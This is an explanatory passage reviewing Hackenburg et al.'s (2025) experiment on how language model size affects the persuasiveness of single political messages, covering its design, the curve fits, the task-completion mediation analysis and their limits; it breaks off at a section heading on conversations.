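# Hackenburg et al. (2025) on model size and single-message political persuasion

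## What did the study test, and how?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write political arguments that shift readers' opinions. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive arguments. They ran a survey experiment with 24 models and 25,982 US adults. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank sharply as size grew. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, two of the most capable models of spring 2024, were not significantly more persuasive than a freely available model with 7 billion parameters.

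### Model size and the expectation of better persuaders

A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text. Its parameters are the numbers in that function that training sets, and their count, given in millions (M), billions (B) or trillions (T), is the usual measure of a model's size. The study counted only active parameters, those a model uses on any given piece of text, because some designs leave part of the network unused at each step. The researchers also tried measuring size by the amount of training text, but this predicted persuasiveness far less well.

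Larger models might be expected to persuade better, because a model's error in predicting text usually falls as it grows, and lower error often goes with better performance on other tasks. But on some tasks performance levels off with size, and on others it gets worse. Before this experiment, nobody had good evidence about which of these patterns political persuasion follows.

In late October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News). By 2026 the prediction had some support. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, described a study in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans. Altman was writing about AI progress in general, however,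 and model size is only one factor in that progress.

More direct evidence came in April 2024, when Anthropic compared five of its Claude models across three generations. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated the claim again. The claims covered 28 topics on which few people hold settled views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration. Among both the compact and the larger models, each new generation was more persuasive than the last, and the newest model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from human writers in persuasiveness. Anthropic described this as a scaling trend, with persuasiveness increasing "as models get larger and more capable". The comparison does not show how much of the trend is due to size, because developers typically also change the training data and methods between generations.

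Persuasion is also expensive to measure. A program can mark a model's answers to a mathematics test, but measuring a message's persuasiveness requires people to read it. Anthropic tried having models score the arguments instead, but the scores matched human judgments poorly. Possible reasons it gave include that models favour their own writing and agree too readily with whatever they read. A study of 24 models therefore needs thousands of human readers.

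Hackenburg and his co-authors tested only static messages, which are fixed texts that a person reads once, like a campaign email or a social media post. Earlier work had shown that such texts can have sizeable effects without being tailored to the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that generic 200-word messages from GPT-4 moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points on average. Messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader's age, party, religion and other traits moved it by 4.8 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

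### The models

Twenty-two of the 24 models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters, so researchers can train the models further. They range from 70M to 72B parameters, roughly a thousandfold, and come from five families: Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), Qwen-1.5 (Alibaba), Llama-2 (Meta), Yi (01.AI) and Falcon (Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute). A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with similar architecture and training text. Comparing models within a family therefore comes fairly close to varying only size.

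The remaining two models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their weights or sizes, so the main analysis assumed a deliberately low 300 billion parameters for each.

The open models had to be trained to follow requests before they could be tested. A base model, which has only been through the first pass of training on large amounts of text, does this unreliably. Asked for an argument about immigration, it may continue the request as if it were the opening of a web page. Developers correct this with instruction-tuning, which is further training on examples of requests paired with good responses. Each developer tunes its models differently, often without disclosing how, so if the study had used the developers' tuned versions, a difference between two models could have come from the tuning instead of the size. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took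 the base models and tuned all 22 on the same 10,000 examples from GPT-4 Alpaca, a public dataset, after filtering out refusals and phrases in which the writer identifies itself as an AI. They tuned the models to comply with the task and did not train them to be persuasive.

A pilot study with 2,325 participants tested whether tuning on 10,000 public examples left a model much less persuasive than commercial tuning does. The researchers tuned three copies of Llama-2-7B, each on 10,000 examples from a different public dataset (OpenOrca, ShareGPT and GPT-4 Alpaca), and compared them with Meta's own tuned version. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness among the four. They chose GPT-4 Alpaca because the model tuned on it wrote messages closest to the length they wanted.

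The pilot is evidence against large differences between the versions. But with so few people per version, it could easily have missed a gap of two or three percentage points, and it covered only one model size. Holding the tuning constant was still a sensible precaution. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later found that post-training (any training after the first pass) mattered more than model scale in persuasive conversations.

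The researchers could not tune the two closed models the same way as the others, so these models kept their developers' post-training. As a result, size and post-training vary together at the top of the size range. If OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models to be less persuasive, the study would understate how much size increases persuasiveness. The authors think this is unlikely because persuasion draws on the same skills as creative writing and argument, so suppressing it would probably also weaken the model's other abilities. They think a developer worried about political persuasion would more plausibly train the model to refuse, but both models wrote every message the researchers asked for.

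### The messages

Each model wrote three messages for each of ten policy stances, for a total of 30 per model and 720 in all. The stances included abolishing the electoral college, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, allowing assisted suicide for terminally ill patients, and placing more restrictions at the US border. All messages on a given issue supported the same side.

The three messages came from three different prompts, because small changes of wording can alter what a model writes. The first began "Write an argument of around 200 words that would persuade someone", and the other two were close paraphrases. None suggested a rhetorical strategy, supplied facts or described the reader. The experiment thus measures what a model produces when given a plain request, and a campaign that refined its prompts might get more persuasive messages from the same model.

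The issues and the human-written messages came from *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023), an experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 messages. Hackenburg et al. used its data to choose issues on which opinion had been shown to move, and on which neither Democrats nor Republicans started too close to one end of the scale to leave room for movement. As a human benchmark, they took ten messages, one per issue, that had already proved persuasive. This selection makes differences between models easier to detect, and probably makes the absolute effects larger than they would be on issues picked at random.

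### One participant's path through the survey

Participants first gave their age, gender, education, ideology and party, answered three questions about politics, and took an attention check. Anyone who failed the check went no further. The experiment proper had eight steps, which are easiest to follow through a single invented participant:

1. A random draw assigns the participant one of the ten issues, say the electoral college.
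2. A second draw decides between an AI-written message (75% probability), a human-written message (5%) and the control group, which reads nothing (20%). The participant gets an AI message.
3. A third draw picks one of four groups of models by size, each with equal probability. It picks the small group.
4. A fourth draw selects a model within that group, for instance Qwen1.5-7B.
5. A fifth draw selects one of that model's three messages on the electoral college, and the participant reads it.
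6. The participant answers four questions about abolishing the electoral college on a scale from 0 to 100.
7. The participant guesses who wrote the message, with options such as a student, a political activist or an AI language model.
8. The researchers explain the study.

The sixth step provides the outcome measure. The supplement to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an earlier study that Hackenburg and Tappin also worked on, contains similar questions. On vaccine mandates, for example, participants said whether mandates are a good response to pandemics, whether enforcing them is a bad idea, whether they have good consequences, and whether they themselves support them. Asking several questions measures an opinion more reliably than asking one.

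The persuasive effect of a message is its readers' average agreement minus the control group's, in percentage points. If readers average 56 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 6 points. The analysis adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge, which makes the estimates more precise.

Unlike in Anthropic's test, participants did not give an opinion on the issue before reading. Anthropic had noted that people who have just stated a view may stick close to it, or may report a change because they think the researchers want one. Random assignment makes the first rating unnecessary, because the control group shows what readers would have thought without a message. The control group read no text, so the measured persuasion includes any effect of simply reading something about the issue, though that effect should be about the same for every model. Participants answered right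 after reading, so the study did not measure how long the change lasts.

### How many people read each model's messages

The draws in steps two to four determine how precisely the study can measure each model. Three quarters of the 25,982 people is about 19,490, and splitting them equally among four size groups gives about 4,870 per group. But the groups contain very different numbers of models, so the expected number of readers per model varies sevenfold.

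| Group | Size range | Models | Readers per model | Readers per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70M to 7B | 14 | about 350 | about 12 |
| Medium | 9B to 40B | 6 | about 810 | about 27 |
| Large | 69B to 72B | 2 | about 2,440 | about 81 |
| Extra-large | GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus | 2 | about 2,440 | about 81 |

Another 5,200 or so people formed the control group, and about 1,300 read a human-written message.

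Group size affects how precisely the study could estimate each model's effect. The standard error of a difference between two group averages is the standard deviation of scores multiplied by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 points, which is plausible on a 0 to 100 scale. The 95% margin of error is then about ±3.3 points for a small model and about ±1.4 for a frontier model. Average effects in the study were a little under 6 points, so rankings among the small models are unreliable. Together, the fourteen small models still provide considerable evidence about the lower end of the size range. The main analysis, which the researchers registered publicly before collecting the data, fitted one curve to all the models at once.

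The study has only 30 messages from each model, whatever its size, and those 30 may by chance be more or less persuasive than the model's usual output. Adding readers would not remove this other kind of noise.

### Who took part

The researchers recruited participants between 9 April and 17 May 2024 through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. All were US citizens over 18 with English as their first language.

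Dropout can bias a randomized comparison if people leave for reasons connected with what they read. In this study, 188 people, fewer than 1%, left after passing the attention check. The study's preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), reports that the dropout rate differed significantly between conditions (p = 0.011). The cause seems to have been Pythia-70M, the smallest model, whose messages were often incoherent. Eight of its readers (2.17%) dropped out, and without that model the difference was no longer significant. Losing eight people is very unlikely to have changed the estimated relationship between model size and persuasion.

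A more serious limit is that the sample leaned liberal, Democratic and female. Hackenburg et al. accept that such people might be unusually open to persuasion, but argue that this would most likely inflate the effects of all messages alike, which need not change the shape of the relationship between model size and persuasiveness. They add that survey experiments on convenience samples tend to give similar results to those on nationally representative ones.

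The reply is reasonable, but it depends on how the sample inflates the effects. If it adds the same number of points to every model's effect, the gain from size is unchanged. If it multiplies every effect by, say, 1.2, the gain from size is also 20% too large, but returns still diminish in the same way. The shape of the relationship between size and persuasion would be in doubt only if the effect of model size differed between liberal or female readers and other readers, and the authors did not test that directly.

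## How does persuasiveness change with model size?

In the study, each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of roughly 3 percentage points in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated this with a preregistered two-step analysis. They then ran an exploratory analysis comparing several possible curves relating model size to persuasiveness. The best-fitting curve levels off at large sizes, and it is the main basis for the forecast that still larger models will be little more persuasive.

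### From 720 messages to one slope

The researchers first estimated the persuasive effect of each message, using a linear regression to compare its readers with the control participants who answered questions on the same issue. These estimates are very rough on their own because so few people read each message. With the standard deviation of 30 points assumed earlier, the 95% margin of error is about ±17 points for a message from a small model and about ±7 for one from GPT-4-Turbo or Claude-3-Opus.

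The second step combined the estimates in a random-effects meta-analysis. This method gives more weight to precise estimates and allows the true effects to differ from one another. In simplified form, the equation is:

effect of a message = a + b × (ln N − c) + issue + model + message + sampling error

Here N is the parameter count of the model that wrote the message, and ln is the natural logarithm. The intercept a is the average effect at a reference size set by the constant c. The slope b is the change in effect for each one-unit increase in ln N. The issue, model and message terms allow some issues, models and messages to be more persuasive than expected from model size alone, and the slope could also vary between issues.

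The analysis also accounted for correlated errors among messages on the same issue, which shared a control group. If the control group for border restrictions happened to be unusually supportive of them, every message on that issue would look less persuasive than it was.

The models were persuasive on average, with an intercept of 5.77 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). Larger models were more persuasive, with a slope of 1.26 (0.65 to 1.87).

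Hackenburg and colleagues describe 5.77 points as the effect of a model of average size, which they give as 37.9B parameters. That is the ordinary average of the 24 parameter counts, with the two closed models set at 300B. But the researchers centred the logarithm of size, and the average of the logarithms corresponds to a model of about 6B, so the correct reference size is unclear. The predicted effect at any given size differs by about 2.3 points depending on which reference size is used. The predicted gap between two sizes is the same either way, so the gaps are safer to use.

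### What a slope of 1.26 means

Doubling a model's size raises ln N by 0.69, whatever the starting size, so the predicted gain is 1.26 × 0.69, or about 0.9 points. A tenfold increase raises ln N by 2.30 and the predicted effect by about 2.9 points, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.3.

Returns diminish because each doubling takes more parameters than the last. Going from 7B to 14B adds 7 billion parameters and about 0.9 points. The next 0.9 points take another 14 billion parameters, and the 0.9 after that takes another 28 billion.

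Returns diminish "sharply" per added parameter but stay constant per doubling of model size, and developers tend to scale up their models by multiples. The log-linear curve implies a gain of 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in size. That is half the average effect of 5.77 points, which does not fit well with the paper's description of frontier models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size. Several of the same researchers later found a curve of this shape for persuasive conversations, with a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) called this a "reliable persuasive return to model scale".

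Using the logarithm of model size could have built diminishing returns into the analysis, so the researchers checked this by adding a quadratic and then a cubic term. If persuasiveness rose in proportion to the parameter count, the results would bend steeply upwards when plotted against ln N, and the quadratic term should pick that up. Neither term was significant, so this test gave no sign that returns per doubling grow with size and no clear sign that they shrink.

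### Comparisons between individual models

The researchers also compared each model directly with Claude-3-Opus, which had the higher estimated effect of the two frontier models. Some much smaller models, including Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, were nearly as persuasive. If the frontier models have 300B parameters, Qwen1.5-7B is about one fortieth of their size.

This is the study's most striking result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the same assumption about the spread of scores, the margin of error on the difference between Qwen1.5-7B and Claude-3-Opus is about ±3.4 points, not counting chance variation in the messages each model produced, so a true gap of 2 or 3 points could easily have failed to reach significance. The log-linear curve predicts a gap of 4.7 points between models with 7 billion and 300 billion parameters.

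Selection is also a problem, because the study included four models of about 7B parameters, each from a different family, and the authors highlight one that did well. A model that stands out in a noisy comparison probably had some good luck and would likely score somewhat lower in a repeat. The contrast does support the more modest claim that a 7B model can write political messages whose persuasiveness is in roughly the same range as that of the best models of early 2024.

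No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages. These proven messages were a demanding benchmark, but there were only ten of them, so the comparison could have missed a difference of a couple of points in either direction.

### Differences between messages and issues

Size explains only part of why some messages worked better than others. The meta-analysis estimated how much effects varied at each level, after taking model size into account:

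| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, between messages | 3.42 points | 2.86 to 3.98 |
| Average effect, between issues | 2.32 points | 1.21 to 4.41 |
| Average effect, between models | 0.98 points | 0.11 to 1.77 |
| Slope on ln N, between issues | 0.87 | 0.52 to 1.56 |

The variation between messages is larger than the predicted gain from a tenfold increase in model size. A campaign that could predict which of a model's drafts would work best might gain more from picking that draft than from switching to a bigger model.

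The slope also varied between issues. A tenfold increase in size would add about 0.9 points on an issue one standard deviation below the average and about 4.9 points on an issue one standard deviation above it. In their 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues contrast affirmative action, where messages had small effects and size helped little, with veterans' healthcare, where both the effects and the gains from size were much larger.

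They offer two readings of this pattern. Returns to size may diminish faster on some issues than on others. Or size may increase persuasiveness by a similar proportion on every issue, which adds more points where people are easier to persuade. If so, issues with larger average effects should also have steeper slopes. The estimated correlation between the two was 0.35, which is consistent with the second reading, but its confidence interval runs from −0.43 to 0.86. Ten issues are too few to tell which reading is right. Under either one, the average slope poorly predicts the slope for any single issue.

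### Checks on the upward trend

Three other checks tested whether something other than size had produced the trend.

The smallest model, Pythia-70M, was an outlier. Readers were much more likely to identify its messages as AI-written, and a model at the far end of the size range can strongly affect a slope. The researchers repeated the analysis without Pythia-70M, and the result held.

Differences between model families were a more serious concern. Five of the seven models below 2B come from the Pythia family. If Pythia models are unpersuasive for a reason unrelated to size, such as their training text, the researchers would wrongly attribute that weakness to size in the full comparison. They added a term for each family so that the slope depended on comparisons between larger and smaller models in the same family. Persuasiveness was still associated with size after this adjustment.

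This check also helps address the closed models' different post-training. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus belong to none of the open-weight families, and the main analysis gives them the same size, so they contribute almost nothing to a slope based on comparisons within families. The finding that larger models are more persuasive therefore does not depend on them.

The last check varied the assumed size of the two closed models. Results were similar for values up to and beyond 1T.

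### Five possible curves

A log-linear curve rises by the same amount each time model size doubles, so it has no maximum and cannot by itself support the claim that persuasiveness is close to a ceiling. For the published version of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with four other curves. They did not preregister this comparison, and they describe it as exploratory.

Three of the alternatives, the log-logistic, logistic, and saturating growth curves, level off at a maximum. The log-logistic curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of size, so it is nearly flat for very small models, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again at the top. The saturating growth curve rises from the start without an S-shape. The fourth alternative, a power law, keeps rising, and multiplying size by a given factor always multiplies the fitted value by the same constant.

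The researchers fitted all five curves to the individual answers of people who had read AI-written messages, and scored the fit in three ways. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower scores are better, both reward a close fit and penalise extra adjustable quantities, which can make a curve fit noise. For cross-validation, they left out one language model at a time, fitted the curve to the other 23, and measured how far the curve's prediction for the missing model was from its actual average.

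| Curve | Levels off? | AIC above the best | BIC above the best | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | No | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve scores best on AIC and BIC, and the logistic curve is marginally ahead on cross-validation. The log-logistic curve beats the log-linear curve by 9.4 points on AIC, which is substantial by common rules of thumb, but by only 1.5 points on BIC, which is negligible by similar rules.

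The two scores differ because the log-logistic curve has one more parameter than the log-linear curve, and BIC penalizes it more heavily. AIC adds 2 points for the extra parameter, while BIC adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is 9.9 for about 19,490 readers. This difference of 7.9 points accounts for almost all of the log-linear curve's lead on BIC.

Even the AIC lead probably overstates the evidence. Fitting the curves to individual answers this way treats each reader as a separate piece of information about model size. But those readers saw only 720 messages from 24 models, and some models will have produced unusually good or bad messages by chance. The preregistered meta-analysis allowed for such chance differences, and its cubic term, which could have captured an S-shape, was not significant.

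Cross-validation avoids part of this problem because it leaves out whole models. On that measure, the log-logistic curve performs better than the log-linear one by 0.07 points. The data clearly reject the saturating growth curve but barely distinguish between the other four.

### Forecasts for larger models

The choice of curve matters little within the range the study covered, but much more beyond it. Using the log-logistic curve, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a message from a 3T model would be less than 1 percentage point more persuasive than one from a 300B model, and a message from a 30T model 1.25 points more persuasive. They estimate a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages from models not specifically trained to persuade.

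Under a power law, the same extrapolation gives a gain of perhaps 5 points. The log-linear curve gives a similar estimate. Its preregistered slope implies a gain of 2.9 points at 3 trillion parameters and 5.8 points at 30 trillion (confidence interval 3.0 to 8.6).

Hackenburg et al. acknowledge that the difference between 1 and 5 points can matter a great deal in politics, for example in an election, and they call for more research to distinguish between the curves. Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger works, was less careful in its public account. It reported the forecast of less than 1 point at 3T and called it "hardly a game-changer", without mentioning that the analysis was exploratory or that a different curve gave a much larger number.

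The forecast also extends far beyond the data. A 30T model would be 100 times the size assumed for the frontier models, and more than 400 times the size of the largest model whose size the researchers knew. Cross-validation does little to support this extrapolation, because when the researchers left out Claude-3-Opus, GPT-4-Turbo was still in the data at the same assumed size. No curve was therefore tested on a model larger than those it had been fitted to.

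### The two closed models at the top

Any levelling off has to show up among the largest models, but above 40B parameters the study has only Llama-2-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and two closed models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus. The evidence on whether the curve flattens therefore depends heavily on the closed models, whose sizes the researchers had to assume.

The main analysis assumes that the two frontier models have 300B parameters, but unconfirmed reports put them at around 1.7T. The lower figure is the cautious choice, because a higher one would spread the same measured gain in persuasiveness over a larger increase in size and make the curve flatter. The preregistered slope predicts a gain of about 1.8 points from 72B to 300B, and about 4.0 points from 72B to 1.7T. If the frontier models are as large as reported, they fall further short of the log-linear prediction.

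Hackenburg and colleagues reran the five-curve comparison with both models' sizes set to 1.7T parameters. The two S-shaped curves gained support, with AIC values roughly 15 to 25 lower than those of the alternatives. They would still fit clearly better than the log-linear curve under BIC, which penalizes complexity more heavily.

This is a good reply to the worry that 300B is too low, but the case for a ceiling still depends heavily on a parameter count that only the developers know. The study counts only active parameters, so if 1.7T is a total count, the relevant figure could be smaller. If it were well below 300B, the evidence for flattening would weaken. The forecast also depends on this count. If GPT-4-Turbo has 1.7T active parameters, a 3T model would be less than twice its size, and even the log-linear curve would predict a gain of only about 0.7 points.

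The other problem is that the closed models had different post-training from the open-weight models. The authors point to the closed models' full compliance with the prompts, but a model can comply and still write less persuasively than it would have with the open-weight models' tuning. Commercial post-training could also have made the closed models more persuasive, in which case part of their advantage would come from the training and the true curve for size would be flatter than the estimated one. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Fitting the curves to the 22 open-weight models alone would avoid both problems, but the data would then stop at 72B parameters.

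### From a "log scaling law" to "diminishing returns"

The description of the curve changed between versions of the paper. The June 2024 preprint called it a "log scaling law" in its title and abstract. The preprint also predicted an "imminent ceiling" on the gains from size, although a logarithmic curve has no ceiling. It based this prediction partly on a separate finding that the frontier models already had perfect scores for writing coherent messages on the assigned topic and side.

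The published version, which added the five-curve comparison, dropped the phrase "log scaling law". Its title refers to "diminishing returns", which fits all five curves. Hackenburg and colleagues also softened two claims in the abstract. They changed "barely" to "only slightly" when describing how much more persuasive frontier models are than much smaller ones, and "will not much increase" to "may not much increase" when describing the effect of further scaling on persuasiveness. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the study shows that larger models persuade more but not whether the gains are about to stop.

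## Why were the larger models more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models were more persuasive because they more reliably did what the prompt asked. Small models sometimes wrote garbled text, strayed from the topic or argued for the wrong side, while the two frontier models never did. If reliability is the only advantage of size, even larger models would be little more persuasive than these two. The data are consistent with this explanation but are far from establishing it.

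In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues called the lack of an explanation for the trend a key barrier to believing in a ceiling on persuasiveness. If larger models persuaded better by using more emotional or moral rhetoric, for example, future models could use much more of it and keep improving.

### The features tested

The researchers looked for an explanation in six features of the messages:

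- **Length:** the number of words.
- **Word variety:** the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
- **Readability:** the Flesch-Kincaid score, a formula based on the length of sentences and words.
- **Moral language:** the proportion of moral language, according to a published dictionary.
- **Emotional language:** the same for emotion, using a different dictionary.
- **Task completion:** whether the message was legible, on topic and on the assigned side.

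When they used these features to predict how persuasive each model was, only task completion was a statistically significant predictor.

This is weak evidence against the other five. With only 24 models, the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. The messages ran from 150 to 250 words, so length also had little chance to affect persuasiveness. The dictionaries measure how much moral or emotional language a message contains, but not how skilfully the writer uses it.

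The list also leaves out the number of factual claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues later found to be closely linked to persuasiveness in conversations with AI.

### How the researchers scored task completion

Each message received a score from 0 to 3. It earned one point if its spelling, punctuation and grammar were mostly correct, one if it was mostly about the assigned issue, and one if it argued mostly for the assigned stance.

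Two of the authors independently rated 200 messages, including 60 from small models, 70 from the large and frontier models, and 10 by human writers. They agreed on 581 of their 600 judgments (96.8%), and a third author settled the rest. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same task. It matched the human ratings 96% of the time, so they used it to score all 730 messages.

GPT-4 matched the human ratings on 99.5% of messages for topic and 97% for legibility, but on only 91.5% for which side a message argued, where it disagreed on 17 of the 200 messages. Failing that last criterion probably reduces a message's persuasiveness the most.

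The percentages are also less impressive if most messages pass. If 90% of the messages argued for the assigned side, a rater that always answered "yes" would be right 90% of the time. Still, the criteria are simple, and random scoring mistakes would usually make task completion look less important than it is. The larger problems are with what the researchers inferred from the scores.

### The argument for task completion

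The argument has four steps:

1. Models with higher task completion scores were more persuasive. The relationship was uneven, with an estimated effect of zero for models that averaged 2 or less, and a strong link between score and persuasiveness from 2.5 to 3.
2. Larger models had higher scores.
3. When the researchers added the score to their main meta-analysis, the slope on model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. The score itself remained a significant predictor.
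4. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus already had the maximum score, so larger models could not improve on them in this respect.

The first three steps are what one would expect if task completion were a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Larger models would be more persuasive because they completed the task more reliably, and size would make no difference among equally reliable models.

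As an invented example, suppose any competent message for abolishing the electoral college moves readers 7 points towards that view, whichever model writes it. A large model always writes competent messages. One in three messages from one small model is off topic and leaves readers' opinions unchanged. One in three from another small model argues for keeping the electoral college and moves readers 7 points in the opposite direction.

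| Invented model | Average persuasive effect | Average task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Large, always competent | 7.0 points | 3.00 |
| Small, off topic one time in three | 4.7 points | 2.33 |
| Small, on the wrong side one time in three | 2.3 points | 2.67 |

The large model is clearly the most persuasive on average because none of its messages fail, while some of the small models' messages do. Its messages are no better than the small models' successful ones, so a model ten times larger would be no more persuasive.

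The example also shows a weakness in the score. An off-topic message loses two points, because it also fails to argue for the assigned stance, while a message on the wrong side loses only one. The model that argues for the wrong side therefore scores higher even though its effect is smaller.

If this account is right, a campaign could get most of the benefit of a large model by using a small one and throwing away drafts that are off-topic or argue for the wrong side. A person can spot these in seconds.

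### Why the evidence for mediation is weak

The researchers could randomly assign readers to messages, but they could not randomly assign size or task completion to models, so either may be correlated with other qualities that affect persuasion. A model that reliably stays on topic may also know more about the issue and organise its arguments better. The task completion score could then predict persuasiveness without causing it, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

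The first step of the argument contains a hint of this. A model that wrote competent messages half the time and off-topic ones otherwise would average 2 points for task completion, and should still be about half as persuasive as a fully competent model. But the estimated persuasive effect at that score was zero. Perhaps many of the failed messages argued for the wrong side and cancelled out the successful ones, or even the messages that passed were weak. The estimate could also be too low, since each small model had only about 350 readers.

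Adjusting for a possible mediator can also give a misleading result. In *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, Simonsohn (2022) uses the example of teachers who randomly assign some classes to weekly quizzes. In this example, both quizzes and a love of mathematics make students study more. If two students study for the same number of hours but only one has quizzes, the other probably loves mathematics more, and may do better in the exam for that reason. Comparing students with equal study hours therefore makes quizzes look less useful than they are. Simonsohn also gives a simulation in which a mediator like study hours appears to explain the whole effect of a treatment but actually explains none of it.

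If a small model has the same task completion score as a large one, it probably has some other advantage that makes up for its size, such as better training data. That advantage may also improve its arguments, so comparing models with equal scores could understate the benefit of size.

Two Qwen1.5 models in the study differed in the amount of training text as well as in size. Qwen1.5-72B is about ten times the size of Qwen1.5-7B, but Alibaba trained the smaller model on more text, about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) against 3 trillion, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' separate study of conversations. The extra text may have narrowed the gap between the two models in both reliability and persuasiveness. This may not matter much, because the amount of training text only weakly predicted persuasiveness, but training data can also differ in quality.

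The researchers did not preregister the mediation analysis, so they could choose the features, the scoring system and the form of the adjustment after seeing the main results. There is no sign that they tried many versions and reported the most striking one, but the finding is exploratory and comes from 24 models, so it needs a new test.

### A lost effect or an uncertain one?

A result that is not statistically significant may still reflect a real effect. Before the adjustment, the slope on model size was 1.26, with a margin of error of about ±0.61. An adjusted slope of 0.6 with the same margin would just miss significance, but it would still imply a gain of 1.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, or 2.8 points for a hundredfold increase.

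The main text reports that the slope shrank towards zero but does not give its new value or confidence interval, which matter more than whether it was statistically significant. A slope close to zero with a narrow interval would be good evidence that size adds little beyond task completion, while a slope of 0.6 would leave nearly half of the original relationship unexplained.

Bocconi University omitted this distinction in its account of the study and drew a firmer conclusion than the analysis supports. It reported that the relationship between size and persuasiveness "disappeared" after the adjustment, and that the frontier models were more persuasive simply because they wrote legible, on-target messages more often.

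### Full marks for an adequate argument

Task completion measures only whether a message is grammatical, on topic and on the assigned side. A weak argument that meets these criteria gets 3 points, the same as a strong one. The frontier models' perfect scores therefore show that they had stopped making basic mistakes, but not that their arguments had stopped improving.

This limits what we can conclude about future models from the fourth step. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if task completion is a mediator, larger models will gain little more from it. Their broader suggestion that persuasiveness has a ceiling also requires that size bring no other advantage, now or later. Larger models might find stronger evidence or anticipate readers' objections better, and neither ability would raise a task completion score that is already at its maximum. The researchers think larger models may have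 persuasive abilities that a 200-word message cannot bring out.

The mediation account fits the S-shaped curve that the researchers preferred. If persuasiveness depends on avoiding basic failures, it should rise quickly as models become competent and then level off. But the two findings come from the same 24 models, so they are not independent evidence for a ceiling. If the small models happened to write unusually weak messages, for example, both analyses would reflect it.

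### Sharper tests

A more direct test would estimate the effect of size using only models that score 3 out of 3 on task completion, which would avoid any assumption about how task completion relates to persuasiveness. If the larger models in this group were still more persuasive, size would have to be linked to persuasion in some other way. A slope near zero, with a narrow confidence interval, would support the proposed explanation and make the forecast of small future gains more credible.

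The paper's main text does not report a slope for fully competent models. A slope estimated from only those models would rest on fewer models and a narrower range of sizes, so it might be too imprecise to settle the question. It would also have the problem Simonsohn describes, because small models with perfect scores may be unusually good in other ways.

A new experiment could better test whether task completion explains the gap in persuasiveness between small and large models. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, recommend adding or removing features of a treatment that should affect some mediators but not others. Researchers could take competent messages from a frontier model, add the kinds of mistakes that small models make to some of them, and randomly assign readers to the original or altered version. This would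 measure how much the mistakes reduce persuasion. If the reduction were much smaller than the gap between small and large models, task completion could not explain most of the gap.

Researchers could also have each model keep writing until it had 30 messages that passed all three checks, and test those messages on readers. This would show how much size helps a campaign that discards failed drafts, but it would not identify every reason for the remaining differences. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warn in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that some obstacles to studying mediators remain even in experiments.

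### From "appears to account for" to "potential mediator"

Hackenburg and colleagues weakened their claim about task completion between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage. They went further in the introduction, writing that size appeared to increase persuasiveness "only to the extent that" it improved task completion. But in the discussion, they advised readers to hold the inference "lightly", because neither size nor task completion was randomly assigned.

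In the published abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues instead report that the relationship with size shrank and lost significance after the adjustment, and they call task completion a "potential mediator". They also moved the caution up to the introduction, where they say that the design does not support strong conclusions about mediation. The result is the same in both versions, but the published wording describes it better, because the preprint's "only to the extent that" would require evidence that size has no other effect on persuasion, which the study does not provide.

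## Do later experiments bear out the forecast for larger models?

The forecast covers only single messages written by a model with no training in persuasion and no information about the reader. Several of the same researchers have since run much larger experiments that go beyond each of these limits. They found that persuasiveness kept rising with model scale, with no clear sign of levelling off, but that post-training could matter more than a tenfold increase in scale. There is still little evidence on static messages from larger models.

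### Model scale in conversations

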